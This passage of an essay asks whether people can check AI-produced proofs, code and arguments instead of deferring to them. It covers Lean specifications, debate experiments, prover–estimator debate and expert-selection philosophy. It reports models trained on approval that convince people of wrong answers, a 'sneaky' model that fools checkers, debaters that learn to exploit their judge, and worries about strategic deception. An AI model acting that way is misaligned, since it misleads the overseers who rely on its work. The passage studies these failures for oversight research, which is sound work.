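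An example in the same study shows how this can happen. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a bad proof of it. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write that argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the right factors. A model whose only target is code that compiles has an incentive to repair or replace a bad argument. When it does, the successful check gives no support to the original argument.

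The theorem can be right even if nobody has checked the paper's argument for it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper needs a referee to check it, as with any other lemma.

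Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. No program can therefore translate every possible text faithfully, though this does not prevent an expert from judging a one-page statement.

Somebody still has to make that judgement. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that by 20 September, 12 days after the release, no outsider was known to have confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements match the official prize problem. The official problem has four versions, and "solving Navier–Stokes" can refer to those that allow an outside force to act on the fluid or to those that don't. OpenAI's theorem addresses the two that allow a force. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a paper on the case without one, which Hindustan Times says mathematicians had tried for decades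 to settle.

### What the Yang–Mills proof established

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force and, in other versions, electromagnetism and the weak force. Its predictions match experiments closely, but nobody had proved that the quantum version is a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved this for pure Yang–Mills theory, which includes the carriers of the force but no matter. The physicist David Gross chaired a committee of five outside experts that reviewed the proof before its release.

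The committee spent most of its effort on the specification. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues reported that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A week later they said they were satisfied. In their fourth statement, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory its model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

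The committee reached its verdict without mastering the proof, which supports the idea that checking can spare us from deferring. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the Lean code runs to about a million lines, and the committee said of the accompanying 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. But five leading experts took two weeks to judge the statement, and someone less expert could easily have accepted the weaker theorem.

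Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, thinks a gap remains because OpenAI's model has proved existence only in a weak sense. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description of the prize problem, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap. (A mass gap means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.) Mathematicians usually construct such a theory by taking a limit of simpler approximations. A compactness argument shows that some selection of the approximations approaches a limit, but different selections may approach different limits. For example, in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the odd-numbered terms have the limit 0 and the even-numbered terms have the limit 1. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists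 Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI acknowledges in its own paper that it has not proved that the infinite-volume limit is unique or that there is a mass gap.

The committee can hardly have overlooked the clause, since Arthur Jaffe is a member and helped to write it. Edward Witten, the clause's other author, called the proof a "very important milestone", according to Mint. Neither fact shows that the proof meets the clause's conditions. Woit questions not the theorem but whether the model proved that "Yang–Mills theory exists" in the sense the prize problem requires, which no proof checker can settle.

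OpenAI's announcement also mentioned "completions of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all the known particles. The committee released that material on 25 November and marked it as unassessed. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the theory in that material has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model uses to give particles mass. If he is right, even a flawless proof about that theory would not apply to the Standard Model.

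### Software that meets its specification

A specification for a program usually covers only part of what people want from it, and a useless program may do well on that part.

| What someone has proved or tested | A useless program that would pass |
|---|---|
| The output is always in order | A sorting program that returns an empty list |
| Unpacking a compressed file restores the original | A compressor that leaves files unchanged |
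| The answers to 20 sample questions are right | A program that has stored those 20 answers |

de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a real counterpart to the compressor. An AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing its output always returns the original data, for inputs of up to about a billion bytes. The theorem is three lines long, and anyone who uses compressed files can understand it. It guarantees that the program loses no data, but not that it makes files smaller. The converted program also passed zlib's existing tests, which presumably cover some of what the theorem leaves out.

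With software, the proof may also be about a different program from the one people use. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) verified cryptographic code written in Rust. Their tools translate the code into Lean, and AI systems prove that the translation meets mathematical specifications, which come from separate libraries and are not written by the AI systems. Lean's kernel checks the proofs. But the proofs are about the Lean translation, so users of the Rust program have to trust the tools that translated it.

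Most programmers rely on tests instead of proofs. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading measure of AI coding ability, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the model's repair. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A test can do this by requiring a detail the bug report never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message. Such a test is incomplete in the sense used earlier. Tests can also be unsound, because a repair may pass them all and still break something they do not cover.

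Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. This is closer to what people want than passing tests, since maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. But it replaces a fixed procedure with a prediction of somebody's judgement, and two good maintainers may disagree. Someone who wants more than passing tests before accepting a program may have to give up some of the certainty that tests offer.

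### Valid reasoning from unchecked premises

When a claim is about the world, a recipient can have a perfect specification and a perfect proof and still lack a reason to believe the conclusion. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients on a placebo died in a drug trial, compared with 30 of 1,000 on the drug. A recipient can confirm that, if the drug made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time. But if someone recorded ten deaths in the drug group as survivals, the true figures are 50 and 40, and luck would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time. The recipient could not discover the false records by repeating the original calculation, because the calculation is still correct.

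The premises of such an argument are like axioms that a user adds to a Lean file. Lean's manual says that a proof that relies on an axiom deserves trust only to the extent that the axiom is true and consistent with the others. Added axioms are unusual enough in mathematics to attract attention, but every empirical argument relies on premises of this kind. In the drug trial, they include the assumptions that the doctors assigned patients at random, that nobody lost track of the sickest ones, and that nobody falsified the records.

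A valid argument guarantees that its conclusion is at least as probable as all its premises being true together. With ten independent premises that are each 95% likely, that minimum is only about 60%. The conclusion may be more likely than that for reasons outside the argument. A checked derivation is still useful because it lists the premises, and any mistake must be in one of them. A recipient who could never have designed the analysis may still be able to check a premise, for example by calling the hospital involved.

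### Writing the specification first

Defenders of the escape can reply that the recipient should write the specification before asking for a proof. Lean's developers recommend something like this when the source may be hostile. A tool called comparator matches the submitted theorem against a trusted file, as with Alpöge's proof, but here the recipient writes that file in advance. The source then cannot change the definitions, and drift midway through a long project cannot affect the final theorem.

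This advice protects recipients from most of the danger of a dishonest source, but not from their own mistakes. If the recipient had written the faulty definition of twin primes, comparator would have reported a perfect match, and a source searching for any proof that passes would probably have found the easy one. The mistakes in miniF2F were also there before anyone asked a program for proofs.

The advice also assumes that the recipient knows what to ask for. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, proved in Lean that the simplest kind of quantum field theory satisfies a set of axioms from a book by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe. As *Formalization of QFT?* points out, physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory, so using those axioms was a choice. The difficulty is greater in quantum gravity. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town told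 Head Topics that there is no agreed statement of what needs to be proved. A source might offer a good theory of quantum gravity, but nobody could have written its specification in advance, because working out what to specify is much of the problem.

Recipients can improve a specification by testing it on cases where they already know the answer. Asking whether 7 and 13 count as twins exposes the bad definition, and the kernel can check the answer. The Yang–Mills committee did something similar on a larger scale when it wrote its stronger tests, though only after OpenAI had submitted its proof. In both cases, the recipient doesn't need to understand how the source found its proof, but does need to know the subject well enough to think of a case that the definition gets wrong.

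## Arguments and subjects without a sound test

The Yang–Mills committee had definitions to argue over and a program to check what followed from them. Most reasons people offer each other come with neither. A historian explains the causes of a war, or an engineer argues for closing a bridge, in ordinary prose, and the reader's main test is whether the argument is convincing. If being convinced counted as a passed check, the escape from deference would cover nearly everything people defer about. Whether it can count depends on how often false arguments convince people and on how the source chose the argument.

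### The most convincing of a thousand

Suppose a false argument convinces a reader once in 1,000 attempts, while a good argument for a true claim convinces her half the time. She starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false. If a source offers the first argument that comes to mind and it convinces her, she should be 99.8% sure of the claim.

Now suppose the source drafts 1,000 independent arguments, can predict how she will react to them, and shows her only the most convincing one. If the claim is true, at least one argument will almost certainly convince her. If it is false, the chance of that is still 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Being convinced should now raise her confidence only from 50% to 61%, although she reads as carefully as before.

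| Arguments drafted | Chance that at least one false argument convinces | Probability that a convincing claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Arguments from one source usually resemble each other, so 1,000 drafts may amount to far fewer independent tries. But a source that learns what the reader finds convincing will need fewer tries than one that guesses.

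Reading the argument again protects her much less than repeating a sum-check protects a verifier, because she will probably miss whatever she missed before.

Selection can mislead her even if the source is honest. Rewarding arguments for being convincing is enough, and developers do this when they train language models on human approval. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the effect in 2024 by giving people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems. After training on approval, the model convinced people more often but was not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

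Some readers are far easier to convince than the one in the example. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that attaching an explanation to an AI system's output can raise people's trust even when its content is random. An explanation that would be equally convincing whether or not the claim was true gives the reader no evidence. Lack and colleagues argue that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. That seems to go too far, since users can test some reasons, such as a pair of factors, but it is a fair warning about reasons that users only read.

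### "Easier than producing" and "easy"

John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, have disagreed since at least 2022 about whether people can evaluate work they could not have done. They are concerned with whether people could delegate safety research to AI systems and judge the results, but their arguments apply to delegation in general.

Christiano thinks checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Confirming that general relativity explains the evidence takes physicists far less effort than inventing the theory did. He thinks the same is true of philosophy papers, though less obviously.

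John Wentworth (2024) replies in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* with examples from his house. He believes that if he picked a keyboard, chair or refrigerator at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. In the discussion that followed, he described getting a sore neck at his desk and only later working out that the screen had made him hold his head at an awkward angle. Buyers who do not notice such faults will not pay to avoid them, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects research outsourced to AI to go wrong in the same way.

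Several replies objected that he was attacking a different claim. People who could never build a chair can tell whether one is comfortable, and people who could never make a water bottle can tell whether one leaks. Hidden faults in a chair would show that checking is as hard as producing only if the buyer could more easily have built a better chair.

"Checking is easier than producing" is easy to confuse with "checking is easy." If a job takes 10,000 hours to do and 1,000 hours to check, checking is ten times easier, but someone with a free weekend can do neither. The escape needs a recipient who can't produce a reason but can run a check that false claims rarely pass. Christiano's comparison could be right about every field even if recipients couldn't run such a check in any of them. But Wentworth's examples do not rule out the escape for the properties that buyers can check, because someone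 who chooses a comfortable chair has gained something.

Wentworth has another argument that depends less on how common hidden faults are. If an AI system must have some property for people to survive using it, and nobody can verify that property, then verifying its other properties is not enough. He suggests the absence of strategic deception as one such property. This seems right about the claim that a system is safe, which is only as well supported as its least supported part. But evidence about the other parts is still useful. As someone pointed out in reply, people can detect some forms of deception, and finding none of those should make them somewhat less worried about the rest.

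Both men have also considered selection. In a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth objected that choosing research proposals because they look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. His counting argument was that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page documents a reviewer would consider good proposals would really be good, because being good is a demanding extra condition. Another participant gave an illustration in which 2^200 possible documents look promising and 2^100 of those are correct. A promising document picked at random would then have about a 1 in 10^30 chance of being correct.

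Christiano answered that the same count would also be a reason to reject proposals by human authors, and that its result barely depends on how good the reviewer is. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but thought that doing good work soon becomes easier if the review is long and includes well-informed critics. Wentworth replied that human authors can judge a proposal by how they arrived at it as well as by the finished text.

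That reply may explain why people trust each other's proposals, but trust based on how an author thinks is ordinary deference. The counting argument also proves little by itself, since no real source picks at random from everything that looks good. Christiano's point about critics is more useful because people can test it. His example is software, where a security flaw is usually much easier to confirm than to rule out. A reviewer could ask a second AI system to look for flaws in the first one's work. Wentworth doubts that this is enough, because juries hear from both sides and are still unreliable. He adds that people who fail to understand a correct criticism usually don't realize it, so they might never notice the cases that count against Christiano.

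### What weaker judges can do

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this by asking judges questions about science fiction stories they could not read. The judges chose between two answers to each question. In a debate, two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single model argued for an answer that was right half the time. People chose correctly 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after a debate. Language models acting as judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%.

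Khan and colleagues also tested selection directly by having the models draft up to 16 arguments at a time and using another model to choose the most persuasive. As lone advocates became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate, because selection helped advocates of wrong answers more than advocates of right ones. In debates, however, more persuasive models made the judges more accurate. So selecting for persuasiveness can help when arguments for the truth are selected this way too.

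The experiment also contained a sound test. When a debater quoted the story, software compared the quotation with the text and marked exact matches, and the judges were told to trust only those quotations. Khan and colleagues say that without this tool, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story. The judges were therefore combining their impressions of the arguments with small certificates, the verified quotations. A genuine quotation can still mislead, but few debates about politics or ethics offer even this kind of check.

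Another approach is to train a source to write reasons that a weaker checker can follow. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems, training a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones and a larger model to play two roles. The larger model was rewarded for getting the small model to accept correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones.

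Studies from 2026 removed some of the advantages that Khan's judges had. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates with no hidden story to quote from. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people across five experiments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose a statement, read one exchange and chose again. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words.

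| Judges | Before or without help | After a lone advocate | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models, in Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People in the debate group, in Carro and colleagues | 41% | – | 58% |
| People in the advocate group, in Carro and colleagues | 51% | 49% | – |

Debate clearly helped and a lone advocate did not, but these judges still ended up right only 58% of the time on questions where guessing would give 50%. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% in Khan's earlier experiment. A confident verdict is therefore useful but fallible evidence in both studies.

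Language models did less well as judges. With no beliefs planted, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven models discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, those in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those in an incorrect minority corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Agreement among copies of one judge is therefore weak evidence, much like agreement among the followers of Goldman's guru.

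In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges that could see everything relevant but were weaker at the task itself. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The weaker model then judged the solution, which the researchers could check against hidden tests or the correct answer. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5%.

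The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, by roughly 7 to 16 points on a score that combines accuracy on right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added almost nothing. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also did less checking with a critic than without one. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges had worked through the problem on its own in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one.

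These two failures resemble the two halves of the deference dilemma. A judge gains nothing by listening to a critic that is no better than it is, and it has no grounds for deferring if it repeats the critic's view without testing it. The critic helped when it was better than the judge and the judge still tested its view. Elasky and colleagues cannot say which failure matters more, because they had only five pairings and the two failures always occurred together. They also warn that their tasks, code and puzzles, have definite answers, and that they have not shown that the result carries over to research plans or essays.

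A model that learns from a judge's verdicts has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses, so a method that works once may fail in training. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training through debate improved a model's mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Compared with a standard method that uses an AI judge, debate reduced reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. With a weakened judge, letting the first debater reply to the critic brought the model's accuracy almost back to the level it reached with the normal judge and no reply. Rebuttals may therefore help during training even if they make no difference to a one-off verdict.

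### When neither side can find the flaw

Christiano's hope for critics depends on whether they can find the flaw. In 2020 he and Beth Barnes described a case where critics can't, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. It had come up in experiments with debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it with prime numbers.

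Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and learns that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false, but neither of them knows which.

Under the debate's rules, Bob picks a claim to dispute. Alice then divides the range covered by that claim into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this until the judge can check a range directly. Each time, Bob has a one in ten chance of picking the range that contains the factor, so the chance that he picks correctly in all of 20 rounds is one in 10^20. He could do better only by factoring the number. The judge therefore almost certainly checks a small range with no factor in it, and Alice wins.

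In this example the judge could also run the Miller–Rabin test, but most subjects have no equivalent. Without one, a flawed argument looks the same to the judge as a good one if every part that anyone examined held up. A critic's failure to find a flaw is therefore good evidence only if the critic would probably have found the flaw if it existed.

In prover–estimator debate, Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. The debate goes like this:

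1. Alice, the prover, answers a question and divides her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.
5. Alice gains points when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named, and Bob loses the same number.

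Bob can now say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each has a 90% chance of containing none. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she will gain 0.1 points nine times in ten and lose 0.9 points one time in ten. On average she gains nothing, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove versions of soundness and completeness. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that stops her from profiting on average, using a limited amount of computing beyond hers. If Alice is honest and knows the answers to all her subclaims, she can earn a positive score whatever Bob does, provided that her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion.

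A chain of ten steps is not very stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be that step, then each has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly false. A claim that most of 60 studies support a drug, when 40 of them do, is more stable. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so the doubt about each would have to reach 25% before the claim could be certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure instability by how many times larger the doubt about the conclusion can be than the doubt about each part. It is 10 for the chain and 4 for the studies.

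This requirement restricts the method a good deal. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a score that shrinks with every level of the debate. With five levels, that score is 1/4,096 of the largest possible reward if the instability is 4, and 1/1,000,000 if it is 10. The limit on Bob's computing also rises more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per level, so ten subclaims multiply it by more than a billion. The method therefore suits claims that rest on a few well-supported parts better than long chains of reasoning. It is incomplete, because it will reject some true claims whose arguments are too delicate, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the safer mistake.

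An earlier version of the paper, which offers a proof about how to catch hidden flaws, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors on the July 2026 version.

The guarantee also depends on the human judge deciding the smallest claims correctly. That is a reasonable assumption if the last question is which version of a software library a company uses, but much less so if it is whether a promise still binds someone after circumstances change, because people may disagree about that as much as about the original question.

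### Obvious fields, subtle fields and islands

When recipients cannot check an argument, they usually judge the person who gave it instead. Nguyen sorts fields by how well outsiders can do this. He calls a field obvious if it produces results whose success an ordinary adult can see. Axe-throwing counts because you can test a supposed expert by handing them an axe and pointing at a target. Aeronautical engineering also counts. Outsiders can't follow an engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which gives them reason to trust the profession and therefore the people it licenses.

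A field is subtle if outsiders have no such test. Nguyen's candidates include abstract expressionist painting, particle physics and number theory. Outsiders can still have reason to trust a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such link to an obvious one.

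Nguyen thinks that ethics and aesthetics are among the most likely islands. An immoral person would not recognise good moral advice, and no field with a visible test seems to depend on jazz critics' verdicts. He does not insist that either is a perfect island, since isolation comes in degrees. He uses "cognitive swamp" for a field that outsiders can test only with great difficulty, and his example is high finance before the mortgage crash.

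People with some judgement of their own can still use experts in a subject without a sound test for expertise. But they choose advisers by their own standards, so people with bad standards tend to choose bad advisers, who make those standards worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. He points out that it can happen without anyone being lazy or malicious, and gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan member looking for moral guidance.

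Proof assistants have changed the position of number theory since Nguyen's paper came out in 2018. An outsider who cannot tell a good proof from a bad one can now usually find out by running a checker. Number theory was already linked to an obvious field, since encryption depends on it, but that link is little help in judging whether a particular new theorem is true, whereas a proof assistant tests the theorem directly.

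The change lets outsiders check many claims in number theory, but not all of them. An outsider still needs somebody to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, and an ordinary adult would need help to run the software. More importantly, a proof assistant tests whether a theorem follows from the axioms, not whether the theorem is interesting or a line of research is promising. Number theorists have to make both of those judgements when they choose problems or colleagues, and the judgements remain as hard for outsiders to check as before.

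Some claims in ethics can be checked too. Suppose someone argues that causing serious suffering for a minor pleasure is wrong, that eating meat does this, and that eating meat is therefore wrong. A proof assistant could confirm that the conclusion follows, and researchers could study how much farm animals suffer. These checks make the argument easier to examine, but neither could confirm the first premise, which is the moral one. An opponent could reject that premise, and an outsider would still have no test for it.

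### Choosing experts without being one

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that outsiders have trouble judging experts well beyond Nguyen's islands. He accepts that Goldman's criteria, such as how well experts answer objections and how many other experts agree, are signs of reliability. But he thinks people need expertise to apply the criteria well in the disputes where they most need help.

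Answering objections smoothly is a sign of debating skill and some familiarity with the subject. A well-prepared industry spokesperson may have more debating skill than a climate scientist. The selection problem also applies to people, since anyone who gets on television to argue a case has probably already shown that they can sound convincing.

Novices also have trouble assessing agreement among experts. People who reject climate science often grant that most scientists accept it, but attribute the agreement to groupthink. A novice can't answer this charge just by finding out whether scientists rely on one another, because they should. A biologist, for example, reasonably accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. Levy thinks that only someone with detailed knowledge of a field can tell whether its scientists rely on one another too much. Counting citations doesn't help either, because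 the dissenters will say that the majority refuses to cite them.

Levy concludes that people use such signs only to extend trust they already have. The same tests that will lead someone who trusts good sources to more of them can lead someone who trusts bad sources further astray. He recommends that we stop looking for criteria that would get a novice out of this position, and work to help people trust better sources in the first place.

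Levy's argument does not undermine checking where checking works, because someone who divides RSA-260 by Lu's number does not have to choose between experts. It also has less force where a field's success is obvious, as in aeronautical engineering. But it makes the alternative to checking look worse, because a recipient who can test neither the argument nor the expert from outside may have no independent grounds for trust. Levy does allow in a footnote that deciding between two experts' answers may take less expertise than answering the question from scratch. Christiano makes the same comparison, but it does not settle whether a novice could have enough expertise to decide.

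### Tests and the training of AI

The availability of tests also affects what AI sources are good at. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what counts as a good solution and a computer can score many attempts quickly and accurately, as with Sudoku. Wei also gives examples where checking takes longer than producing. Checking every factual claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

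People can sometimes make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests for a program. *Can we safely automate alignment research* applies a similar idea to safety research. It is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate by experiment or with formal methods, and proposes using large amounts of such work to help with the rest, which it calls conceptual. The label describes how people can evaluate the work, so Einstein's theory of relativity would not count as conceptual, however original it was, because physicists could test its predictions. The proposal depends on whether progress on the testable work makes the conceptual work easier to judge, and reviewers would have to assess that without a sound test.

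In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI is improving fastest at the work recipients can most easily check.
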